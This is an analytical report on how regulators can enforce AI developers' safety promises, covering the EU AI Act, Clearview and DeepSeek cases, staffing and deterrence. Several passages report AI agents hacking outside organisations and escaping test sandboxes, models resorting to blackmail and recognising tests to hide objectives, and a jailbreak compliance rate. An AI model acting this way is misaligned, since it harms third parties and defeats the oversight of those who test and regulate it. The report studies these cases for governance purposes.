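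The procedure also covers only part of what developers promise. The Commission can make a commitment binding only if the developer offers it in a dialogue and it addresses a systemic risk in the EU, so the Commission cannot unilaterally declare a sentence from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy binding. A promise to fund safety research would probably not qualify, but a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, like the one Anthropic made in September 2026, might qualify if it would reduce a particular risk.

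A developer will offer a serious commitment only if it expects something worse otherwise. DeepSeek agreed to display its warning to Italian users because the Italian Competition Authority already had a case against it. To have much bargaining power, the Commission would need a comparable case, built on good evidence from information requests or its own tests. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult outsiders before it accepts commitments, whereas in competition cases it must publish a summary and invite comments. Consulting rivals and researchers could help it spot commitments that sound strict but change nothing. The Commission does not appear to have made any AI commitments binding yet.

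### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while a legal analysis on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because Mätzler was in a good position to know, as his firm acts as a representative for model providers, and because 29 August was a Saturday.

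Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its requests "Simple request for information", but the analysis on Mondaq calls them legally binding. The Act distinguishes between simple requests, which a company may ignore, and requests by formal decision, but only for AI systems. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said in advance that requests for information would "become mandatory" in August. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume that it may ignore a request because it is titled "simple".

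The AI Office sent two sets of questions. In one, it asked developers of some of the world's most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies to provide summaries of their training content and explain how they comply with copyright law. These companies had not published the summaries and had not taken part in informal talks. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

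Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. It describes the replies of all 30 or more companies as being about safety and security, but Mondaq's account and Soares's September article treat the questions about training content as a separate matter. It is therefore unclear whether the AI Office has asked any Chinese developer about safety or only about copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell which Chinese companies replied.

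A request is not a finding of wrongdoing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests for training summaries a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Still, the AI Office had put formal questions to developers in several countries within a month of gaining its powers, while the FTC took almost nine years to bring its first Safe Harbor case.

### Whether the Act covers accidents during testing

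OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, according to Luca Bertuzzi's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 14 October 2026). The Commission was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Bertuzzi's report without independently verifying it, says that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Both had also briefed the Commission before announcing the incidents, according to officials cited in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express).

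Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. On one reading, an agent that escapes from a laboratory during an internal test is outside the Act, however much damage it does. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

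The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until the company retires it. The wording of Article 55 gives this reading considerable support, because it refers to risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development would also make little sense if the Act did not apply to unreleased models.

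If the exclusion covers all internal testing, the reference to development in Article 55 has hardly any effect. But if the Commission is right, the exclusion is much narrower for the most advanced models than its wording suggests. A court could reconcile the two readings by letting companies do research freely while requiring them to contain its dangers. OpenAI could then test an agent's hacking ability but would have to keep the agent inside the sandbox. That seems the more sensible result, but no court has considered the question.

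The exclusion may also matter less in OpenAI's case than the lawyers suggest. Article 2(8) covers only testing done before a model reaches the market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The lawyers' argument is stronger for the unreleased model involved.

Even if the duties apply, the remedies are poorly suited to the situation. The Commission can hardly withdraw a model from the European market when the company has never offered it there. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had fixed the fault or shut the model down. He suggested that regulators examine whether OpenAI and Anthropic had kept their commitments under the code, and clarify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves the problem.

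OpenAI's conduct earlier in the year is a simpler test of the code. In May its models escaped from a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so OpenAI's failure to report would be as easy to establish as a missed Risk Report, provided that the incident was serious enough and that the Act covers testing. But the incident and the attack on Hugging Face both took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine OpenAI began. OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents, but its lawyers would probably argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct.

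## Enforcing against a developer with no local assets

The European Commission can fine a foreign developer under the AI Act, but it then has to collect the money. OpenAI would probably pay, because it has staff and paying customers in Europe. A developer with neither could ignore the fine, as the American company Clearview AI has ignored most of the European authorities that ruled against it.

### Clearview's unpaid fines

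Clearview collects photographs of faces from the internet without asking the people in them for consent, and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces and security agencies. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the system returns other pictures of that person with links to their sources. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, Max Schrems's organisation.

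Five European authorities have fined it for breaking data protection law:

| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

France penalized Clearview a second time because the company had sent no proof that it had obeyed the first decision, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition*. The Dutch authority threatened a further €5.1 million in penalties if the violations continued.

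The fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of this by April 2025, the Greek newsroom Solomon found in *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). It apparently had not deleted Europeans' data either. The British fine is still in dispute.

Some of the authorities never expected to be paid, and the Dutch one admitted this at the time, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority there had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum fine to "name and shame" Clearview. Bad publicity in Europe probably matters less to Clearview, whose customers are mostly police and security agencies elsewhere, than it would to a chatbot company that wants the public to trust it.

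### Delivering the decision

An authority normally has to notify a firm of a decision before enforcing it. Greece sent its decision to fine Clearview through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, where the company lists its legal address. In September 2024, more than two years after the fine, the consulate recorded that nobody from the company had come to collect the document. Italy also tried to notify Clearview through New York and received no reply. Its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm.

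In April 2025 Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's Garante, said he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview formally. He hoped that an American judge could then order the company to comply, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. An American court may refuse to recognise a foreign judgment if the defendant did not learn of the case in time to defend itself, and formal notice would remove that objection. But Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments* explains that courts care more about whether the defendant had adequate notice than about how it was delivered. Clearview commented publicly on several of the fines, so it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know about them.

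If California sued DeepSeek, the state's attorney general would normally have to send the court papers through the Chinese Ministry of Justice, because China does not accept foreign court papers by post. This can take many months.

### Whether the law covers the firm

Clearview denies that European law applies to it. After the Dutch fine, its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said that the company had no place of business and no customers in the EU. Fortune (2024) reported that Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, had made the same argument about France in 2022. He also said that a photograph does not show whether someone is French, and that Clearview therefore could not delete French residents' data. This is a poor defence, because it means Clearview cannot claim to have excluded Europeans from its photographs.

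The GDPR covers foreign firms that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, even if they sell nothing there. Britain kept this rule when it left the EU, and it is the only European country where Clearview appealed. In October 2023 a British court, the First-tier Tribunal, ruled that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over the company. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

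Clearview had argued that it was exempt because its work supported its clients' policing and national security, which are functions of foreign states and so outside the scope of EU law. The Upper Tribunal held that the exemption covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. It also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for later use, even if no human watches them. The law also covers a company whose processing relates to monitoring by someone else, such as its customers.

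The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Clearview argues that the law covers only companies that monitor people themselves, and that deleting the data would put it out of business (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International, a campaign group that has joined the case, replies that only governments can claim a government's immunity. It argues that the appeal fails if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Even if the Commissioner wins, the First-tier Tribunal must still decide whether Clearview broke the law, and nobody would try to collect the £7.5 million fine before then.

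The Court of Appeal for British Columbia also ruled against the company in February 2026, holding that collecting residents' data can connect a foreign company to the province even after it has stopped doing business there, according to BLG's *Beyond BC* (2026).

In the United States, a court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. The defendant must usually have directed its activities at the state, and the claim must arise from or relate to those activities. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California allowed a Californian to sue the Canadian company Shopify in that state for allegedly installing tracking software on his phone and taking his data. It did not matter that Shopify treated customers elsewhere the same way. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could use this ruling against DeepSeek if it made false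 safety claims to Californians in its app. He would have a harder case if DeepSeek had only published a model that Californians downloaded from another company's site.

If DeepSeek did not appear in court, Bonta could ask for a default judgment, which a court can grant without hearing the defendant. He would then have to collect any penalty from a company in Hangzhou.

### Why foreign courts do not collect fines

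American courts often enforce foreign judgments that order one private party to pay another, but not foreign fines. Lawyers call this the penal law rule, and the US Supreme Court discussed it in *Huntington v. Attrill* in 1892. Most states have since adopted one of two model laws on foreign money judgments, both of which exclude fines and penalties.

Courts still apply the rule. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York refused to hand over $6.8 million owed to Brazil under a Brazilian penal judgment. The American Law Institute reports that a court in the Northern Mariana Islands, an American territory, refused to recognise a South Korean criminal judgment under the same rule.

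Kastlová (2024) concludes in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, a study for the EDPB, that GDPR fines would very probably be "effectively unenforceable" in the United States. An American court would ask whether the payment was meant to compensate someone or to punish the firm, and a GDPR fine is clearly a punishment. In theory a court could enforce one out of comity (courtesy between states), but Kastlová knows of no precedent. According to Solomon, Herveg (2021) had warned in *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations against entities*, before any authority fined Clearview, that such fines might be uncollectable.

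The exceptions would not help much. Some treaties on criminal matters provide for the collection of fines, and a federal law lets the US Attorney General ask a court to enforce a foreign confiscation order. The Attorney General decides whether to do so, and Solomon notes that the Trump administration has framed European penalties on American technology companies as unfair.

Compensation has a better chance of being enforced than a penalty. An Arizona court once recognised an order to repay a foreign regulator's investigation costs because the payment was not a punishment. Kastlová suggests that authorities refer injured people to the courts to claim damages, or refer the case to the FTC, which can act under American law. Neither route helps much against a developer that skips a safety test, because there may be no injured person and no breach of American law.

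### Criminal charges against managers

In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add criminal penalties to the administrative fines, and Austria has done so for certain violations. Prosecutors don't have to act on the complaint. If they do, they can charge individuals and use EU-wide procedures, so a manager who travelled to Europe could be arrested. If the managers stayed in the United States, Austria would need the US to extradite them, which it normally does only for conduct that is a crime in both countries.

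The Dutch authority has looked into fining Clearview's directors personally. According to Tech Monitor, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said directors are liable if they know of the violations, can stop them and choose not to. The authority declined to tell Solomon how the inquiry was going. It could presumably collect a fine only from directors with money in Europe.

A European supervisor could not simply copy this approach for AI safety, because the AI Act contains no criminal penalties for model providers. A parliament that wanted to add them would have to define the offence precisely, for example as submitting false test results.

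### DeepSeek and the two Italian authorities

DeepSeek gave Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, much the same answer as Clearview had given the Dutch, but it took a different approach to the Italian Competition Authority (AGCM). In June 2025 the AGCM opened a case over "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that chatbots sometimes produce. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*, the AGCM suspected that DeepSeek was not warning users clearly enough and that this was an unfair commercial practice under the Consumer Code. Until then, DeepSeek's only warning had been a generic notice.

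The case ended in binding commitments. The AGCM accepted DeepSeek's offer on 16 December 2025, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, and Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported the closure on 5 January. According to the announcement of 30 April 2026, which also covered the cases against Mistral and the Turkish operator of Nova AI, the three companies had already added the warnings. DeepSeek had also agreed to invest in technology to reduce hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely. The AGCM imposed no fines, PPC Land (2026) reported.

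DeepSeek has not explained publicly why it cooperated with the AGCM but not the Garante. The AGCM's easier terms are a more likely reason than fear of a fine, since the AGCM would have had as much trouble as the Garante collecting money in Hangzhou. The Garante had ordered DeepSeek to limit its use of Italians' data, which would in practice have meant giving up its Italian users. The AGCM accepted some extra text and a loosely worded promise to invest, and it did not make DeepSeek admit to breaking the law. Mistral, which Italy can reach easily through the EU, accepted similar terms, so they were probably easy for any company to meet.

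Firms without local assets have sometimes accepted more burdensome demands to keep a market. In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI, which then had no office in the EU, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI itself blocked Italian users from ChatGPT and restored the service about four weeks later, after improving its privacy information and adding an age check.

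In February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea on the recommendation of the country's data protection authority. It admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law and appointed a local representative. It resumed downloads in April after changing its practices. This suggests that DeepSeek will cooperate with a foreign supervisor when it wants access to the market and the required changes are manageable.

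### Blocking a service and pressing local firms

A supervisor that cannot collect a fine can make it harder for people in its own country to use the developer's service. It does this mostly by giving orders to other companies, which have local assets to lose.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering internet providers to block the website | Most casual use | Use through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country |
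| Removing the app from app stores | New downloads on most phones | Apps already installed, and the website |
| Ordering cloud companies to stop hosting the model | Commercial services that run it on local servers | Services hosted abroad, and private copies |
| Penalising businesses that use the model | Open use by firms with something to lose | Private use, and secret use by employees |
| Excluding the developer from public purchasing | Sales to government bodies | All private use |

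Each measure needs a legal basis, and the Garante lacked one for making Italian providers block DeepSeek's website. EU product safety rules allow authorities to require that access to a website be restricted, but only as a last resort against a serious risk. The AI Office can use these rules against AI systems such as chatbots, but it is less clear whether a developer's failure to test the underlying model would be grounds for doing so.

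App stores decide some cases themselves. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content after the developer declined to withdraw it. The EU's Digital Services Act required the two companies to consider the report but let them decide whether they agreed with it.

Pressure on business users can keep a company out of a market. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview was illegal and could lead to heavy fines. The threat works because Dutch organisations, unlike Clearview, cannot escape a Dutch fine. But the warning does not stop Clearview from collecting Dutch people's photographs and selling searches to American police. A similar warning about an untested AI model would protect a company's customers, but not people harmed by someone using the model abroad.

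Orders to cloud companies can harm those companies more than the developer. Microsoft and Amazon both began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on their own cloud services within days of its release in January 2025. A European supervisor could easily act against both, but they were running copies of a model that DeepSeek gives away, so an order to stop would have harmed them and their customers more than it harmed DeepSeek.

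Public purchasing matters most to companies that sell a lot to governments. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. EU public bodies have considerable freedom to exclude Chinese bidders, because the Court of Justice held in *Kolin* in 2024 that bidders from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU, such as China, have no right to equal treatment. A ban can protect the government's own data, but DeepSeek would lose little revenue from it, while OpenAI or Anthropic might lose a great deal.

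### Compulsory local representatives

Some laws try to solve the problem in advance by requiring foreign firms to appoint a local representative, as the AI Act does for model providers. The GDPR has had such a rule since 2018, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has had one since 22 January 2026.

| | GDPR, Article 27 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint a representative | Most firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor them | Foreign AI companies above certain thresholds of revenue or Korean users |
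| Main tasks | Dealing with authorities and individuals, and keeping records | Submitting the results of safety measures and helping to show compliance |
| Maximum fine for not appointing one | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The Dutch case against Clearview cited its failure to appoint a GDPR representative, among other violations, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The same authority had fined the website Locatefamily.com €525,000 for having no representative, a decision announced in 2021. In late 2023 the authority was still asking how to collect the money, and the EDPB commissioned Kastlová's study partly to find out. Such fines are hardest to collect from the firms that most need a representative, because those firms have nobody in the EU to receive the fine.

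Even when a firm does appoint a representative, the supervisor gains little more than someone to contact. According to Mondaq, the EDPB's guidelines allow authorities to start enforcement through the representative, but to hold it liable only for its own duties, such as keeping records and answering requests for information. In 2021 the High Court in London likewise dismissed a claim against a representative over breaches by the company it represented. Under binding corporate rules, by contrast, a European company accepts liability for the rest of its group. Few businesses would accept that liability for an unrelated company, and those that did would charge a great deal.

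The Korean law deals more directly with AI safety. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, must assess and reduce risks and report the results to the government. A foreign developer must appoint a representative if it had total revenue of a trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. DeepSeek might fall below all three thresholds. The law treats a representative's breach of its duties as the developer's own, so a developer cannot blame its representative for a missing report.

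The Korean government has promised not to impose fines under the Act for at least its first year, so there is no record of how the rule works when enforced. A fine of $20,000 would matter little to a large developer, and might be less than the cost of hiring a representative. The government would probably have to rely on developers' wish to stay in the Korean market, as the data protection authority did with DeepSeek.

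### Why open-weight models escape most of these measures

If OpenAI agreed to withdraw a dangerous model from Europe, it could switch off access on its own servers. DeepSeek could not do this with an open-weight model, because it does not know who has copies and cannot delete them. If the Commission asked for a recall, even a fully cooperative developer could only stop its own distribution of the weights.

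A supervisor could ask Hugging Face to take a model's files down, but users could still get them from other platforms or from one another. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it.

For now, the size of the most capable models limits this problem. DeepSeek's full R1 model has 671 billion parameters, so its files take up hundreds of gigabytes and it needs a powerful server to run at a useful speed. Most people who want to use it need a hosting company, which a supervisor may be able to reach. But DeepSeek also released much smaller models trained on R1's answers, and some of these run on an ordinary laptop. They are less capable than R1, though small models have been improving quickly.

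European law can also shift some of the responsibility to local businesses. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly prohibits the use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's provider. The licence for several of the Chinese company Tencent's Hunyuan models, for example, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. A software firm in Milan that sold a product based on one of them would have to meet the AI Act's duties itself, and the authorities could collect a fine from it. The firm could not easily do the developer's tests, so it would probably choose another model.

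None of this stops a private user, or a criminal who has already downloaded the model. A supervisor has much more influence before release, when the developer still holds the only copies and may want something from the supervisor. After release, the supervisor can mainly penalise local hosts and businesses, or require better testing before the developer's next model can enter the market.

Publication does make testing easier, because a supervisor can download the model and run it without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published results from testing DeepSeek models on its own servers, but by then anyone could already have downloaded the models. The Center found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the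 American models.

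## What a supervisor needs in order to enforce

A supervisor must be able to detect possible breaches of a safety promise, gather proof that would satisfy a court, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. It also needs enough independence to act against a powerful company. Data protection authorities need the same things to enforce privacy promises, but most of these things are harder to obtain for safety promises. Testing even an open-weight model, which anyone can download, requires engineers who can run the tests. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, the supervisor also needs access to it.

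### How a supervisor learns of a breach

If the manufacturer's subsidiary in Pune leaks employees' bank details, someone may lose money and complain. The GDPR also requires companies to report serious data breaches. A skipped safety test prompts no such complaint or report. If the developer in Singapore releases a model without testing whether it can carry out cyberattacks, the model still works as its customers expect. Even if a criminal later uses it to break into a hospital's network, the attack does not show whether the developer ran the test.

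A developer's own staff are most likely to know whether it is keeping its published safety commitments. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The AI Office has its own whistleblower channel, and the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). These measures help only if an employee comes forward or the Commission already has a reason to investigate.

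A supervisor can also check compliance without a tip-off. Few companies build the most capable models, so the supervisor could ask each one for its test records at every release. The FTC could hardly do the same for the thousands of companies in the Data Privacy Framework.

### Staff, budgets and the number of firms

| Supervisor | Relevant staff | Firms it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit | 36 (July 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models, probably one or two dozen |
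| EU AI Office, safety and regulation units together | 71 (July 2026) | More than 30 model providers, and some AI systems |
| FTC | About 40 on privacy and data security (2019) | Over 3,700 Data Privacy Framework members, and most other American businesses |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | About 500 in all (2019) | Nearly every organisation in Britain that handles personal data |
| California Department of Justice | An AI expert and several technologists, planned in November 2025 | Large developers under SB 53, and all businesses under consumer law |

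The figure of 36 comes from Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays a Politico report, gives 37, and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The FTC and British figures are old and come from a letter to Congress by Joseph Simons, then the FTC's chairman, who was arguing that his agency was understaffed.

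On these numbers, the AI Office has two or three safety staff for each developer, while the FTC had one privacy employee for roughly every 90 current Framework members. But an FTC official can confirm a false claim of membership in minutes, whereas properly evaluating one AI model could take a team weeks. Developers also have far more staff than the AI Office. Anthropic promises to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, more than five times the staff of the AI Office's safety unit.

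The AI researcher Théophile Touzet thinks the work will probably take more than 150 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare. These are informed guesses, since nobody has supervised such developers before, but both imply that the present unit is several times too small. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the safety and regulation units in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, but even if it fills them all, the two units will have only about 110 people in total.

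The posts may be hard to fill because the Commission's rigid pay scales cannot match what AI companies offer. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. The unit has still attracted some specialists. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* mentions recruits from Google, the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute started with £100 million from the government, more than twice the AI Office's initial €46.5 million.

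The AI Office can borrow expertise from its Scientific Panel and the EU's cybersecurity agency, but it now also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as systems on the largest online platforms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, warns it against spending all its enforcement resources on hacking and loss of control. Her warning is reasonable because the AI Act covers many other risks, but following it might leave even a larger office with few people to check safety tests.

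California's plans look modest by comparison. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease and colleagues. His consumer lawyers can do some of the work without them, such as comparing a press release with a company's emails, but he would need the technologists to judge whether a test of a model was any good.

### What each promise takes to prove

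| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Access the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report every six months | No report after six months | Public documents |
| Test a model before release | No test results from before the release date | Internal records and interviews with staff |
| Protect model weights from theft | Weak access controls, or logs of unauthorised copying | Internal records and a security inspection |
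| Make the model refuse to help with weapons | The model gives such help | Ordinary use of the model |
| Withhold a model that is too good at hacking | A test score above the developer's limit | The model before release, with its safeguards switched off |
| Release only models without hidden objectives | Signs inside the model that it is pursuing another goal | The model's weights, and methods that are still experimental |

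Internal records are enough for most privacy cases. A supervisor of AI developers can use the same kind of evidence to show that a developer skipped a test. If the developer ran the test, the supervisor may have to show that it was too weak to meet the commitment, which takes technical judgement and often access to the model.

Internal records can be hard to obtain. California complains that OpenAI has given thin answers to its subpoenas, although OpenAI denies stonewalling. An investigator who receives little more than published material cannot easily tell whether better records exist or which ones to request by name. A court also cannot make a company hand over records it never made. A safety promise is therefore much easier to enforce if the developer must also keep dated results of each test.

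The AI Office has an advantage here because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its turnover for withholding documents or access to a model, tportal reports. The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is the same, so a developer cannot count on a smaller fine by hiding evidence.

### Whether testing a model's behaviour is enough

Even full cooperation might not settle whether a model has a hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that regulators draw conclusions that their tests cannot support. Most safety tests are behavioural, meaning that testers give the model tasks and watch what it does. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough, but they cannot rule out a hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during the test behaves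 exactly like a model that has none.

Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which models could distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the supervisor learns little about how it will behave afterwards.

The paper compares the access that each law's evidence seems to require with the access that outside evaluators can get, and calls the difference the audit gap. It considers the gap under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act closable if developers gave evaluators secure, controlled access to their models. It rates the gap under SB 53 as worse, because checking claims about catastrophic risk would require a kind of access that independent evaluators do not yet have on any scale.

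Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let outside evaluators examine a model's internal workings before release, and they want laws to limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry. One method of examining a model's internal workings is the linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This result is impressive but a weak basis for a penalty, because if 10 answers in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 100 honest ones. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods of this kind are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

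A supervisor has to prove that a developer broke a promise, which rarely requires proving that a model is safe. Many promises concern what the developer does, such as running a test or restricting access to the weights, and a supervisor can prove breaches of these with ordinary records. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability.

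The argument that no test can rule out a hidden objective can even help a supervisor. If it is correct, a developer that tells the public its tests have ruled one out lacks a reasonable basis for the claim. The FTC could call that claim deceptive without looking inside the model.

The paper may also understate what the AI Office can do. Its ratings are based on the access that outside evaluators had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand a model's weights, though it would still need people who can examine them.

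The reply is weaker for the promises that matter most. To enforce Anthropic's conditional promise to delay a dangerous model, for example, a supervisor would have to assess the company's safety argument, which could depend on whether the model is hiding something. On this narrower point, Seth and Sankarapu are right that better-run behavioural tests would not be enough.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it would cost more, on average, than it would gain. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. If p is the probability that the supervisor detects the breach and makes the fine stick, F is the fine and G is the company's gain, the fine deters the breach when:

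p × F > G

Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion has promised to run a safety test that takes one week. If it skips the test, it can start selling its new model a week earlier, which is worth at most one week's revenue, or about $385 million.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter the developer even if California were certain to catch it. The developer earns that much in about 26 minutes. The attorney general could ask a court to count several violations, but it would take 385 at the maximum penalty to equal the gain.

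Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the AI Act caps fines at 3% of turnover, which is $600 million for this developer. A fine of that size would deter it only if the probability of detection exceeded 385 ÷ 600, or about 64%.

A developer with ten times the revenue would face the same 64% threshold, because its fine and its gain would both be ten times as large. The length of the test matters more. The maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, equals about 11 days' revenue, so a developer that saved a month by skipping a test could gain more than the fine even if the Commission always caught it.

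These figures overstate the developer's gain, because revenue is not profit and most customers who cannot buy the new model this week will buy it next week or keep paying for the old one. The developer permanently loses sales mainly if a rival wins the customers first. If its gain were a tenth of a week's revenue, the AI Act's maximum fine would deter it at a detection probability of about 6%, but SB 53's $1 million cap would still be far too low.

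The fine is also a weaker deterrent than its size suggests. If the Commission had an even chance of noticing the skipped test and a 60% chance of then proving it, the probability of doing both would be 30%, and the expected cost of a $600 million fine would be $180 million. The Commission may also impose less than the maximum, or take years to impose anything. Lawfare notes that none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within the first year.

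A fine also deters a company only if it would have to pay, and a developer with no local assets might not have to. In 2025 the Chinese company Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty in an FTC case about children's location data, but the FTC suspended it because Apitor could not afford to pay, according to a review of the year's privacy cases on Mondaq.

If a court can make the developer give up its gain as well as pay a fine, deterrence requires p × (F + G) > G, where p is the probability of detection, F is the fine and G is the gain. Under the AI Act, this lowers the necessary probability from 64% to 39%. It would do little under SB 53, where the fine is only $1 million. A developer that was caught would end up roughly where it started, so detection would have to be almost certain to deter it.

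An order to keep the model off the market could cost the developer more than either. Under the same generous assumption about lost revenue, a two-week suspension would cost about $770 million. Damage to the developer's reputation might cost even more, at least if its customers include hospitals and banks that care whether it keeps its commitments.

The same calculation applies to a privacy promise, but a company can often compensate the victims of a privacy breach. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could do more damage than its developer could pay for. Even a fine that exceeds the developer's gain may therefore be far too small for the harm, so a supervisor also needs the power to stop a release.

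### Independence from governments and developers

The Supreme Court has confirmed that a president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, and the agency had already changed its approach to AI before the ruling. According to Mondaq, its interest in AI safety declined during 2025 and it focused more on exaggerated claims about what AI products can do. That December, following the White House's AI Action Plan, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose AI service wrote customer reviews with invented details. The order, then about a year old, had barred Rytr from selling the service for 20 years.

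The decision shows that a developer under an order may have reason to wait for a change of government. It is not clear proof of political interference, because Andrew Ferguson had objected to the case before he became the FTC's chairman, and the commissioners argued that nobody had shown that anyone published a false review.

European law requires data protection authorities to be independent, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. The Commission says the office is also responsible for promoting AI innovation. Dagens PS reports that Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, fears Washington will treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. A Commission that wanted a trade agreement could be tempted to delay a fine against OpenAI, though this does not seem to have happened.

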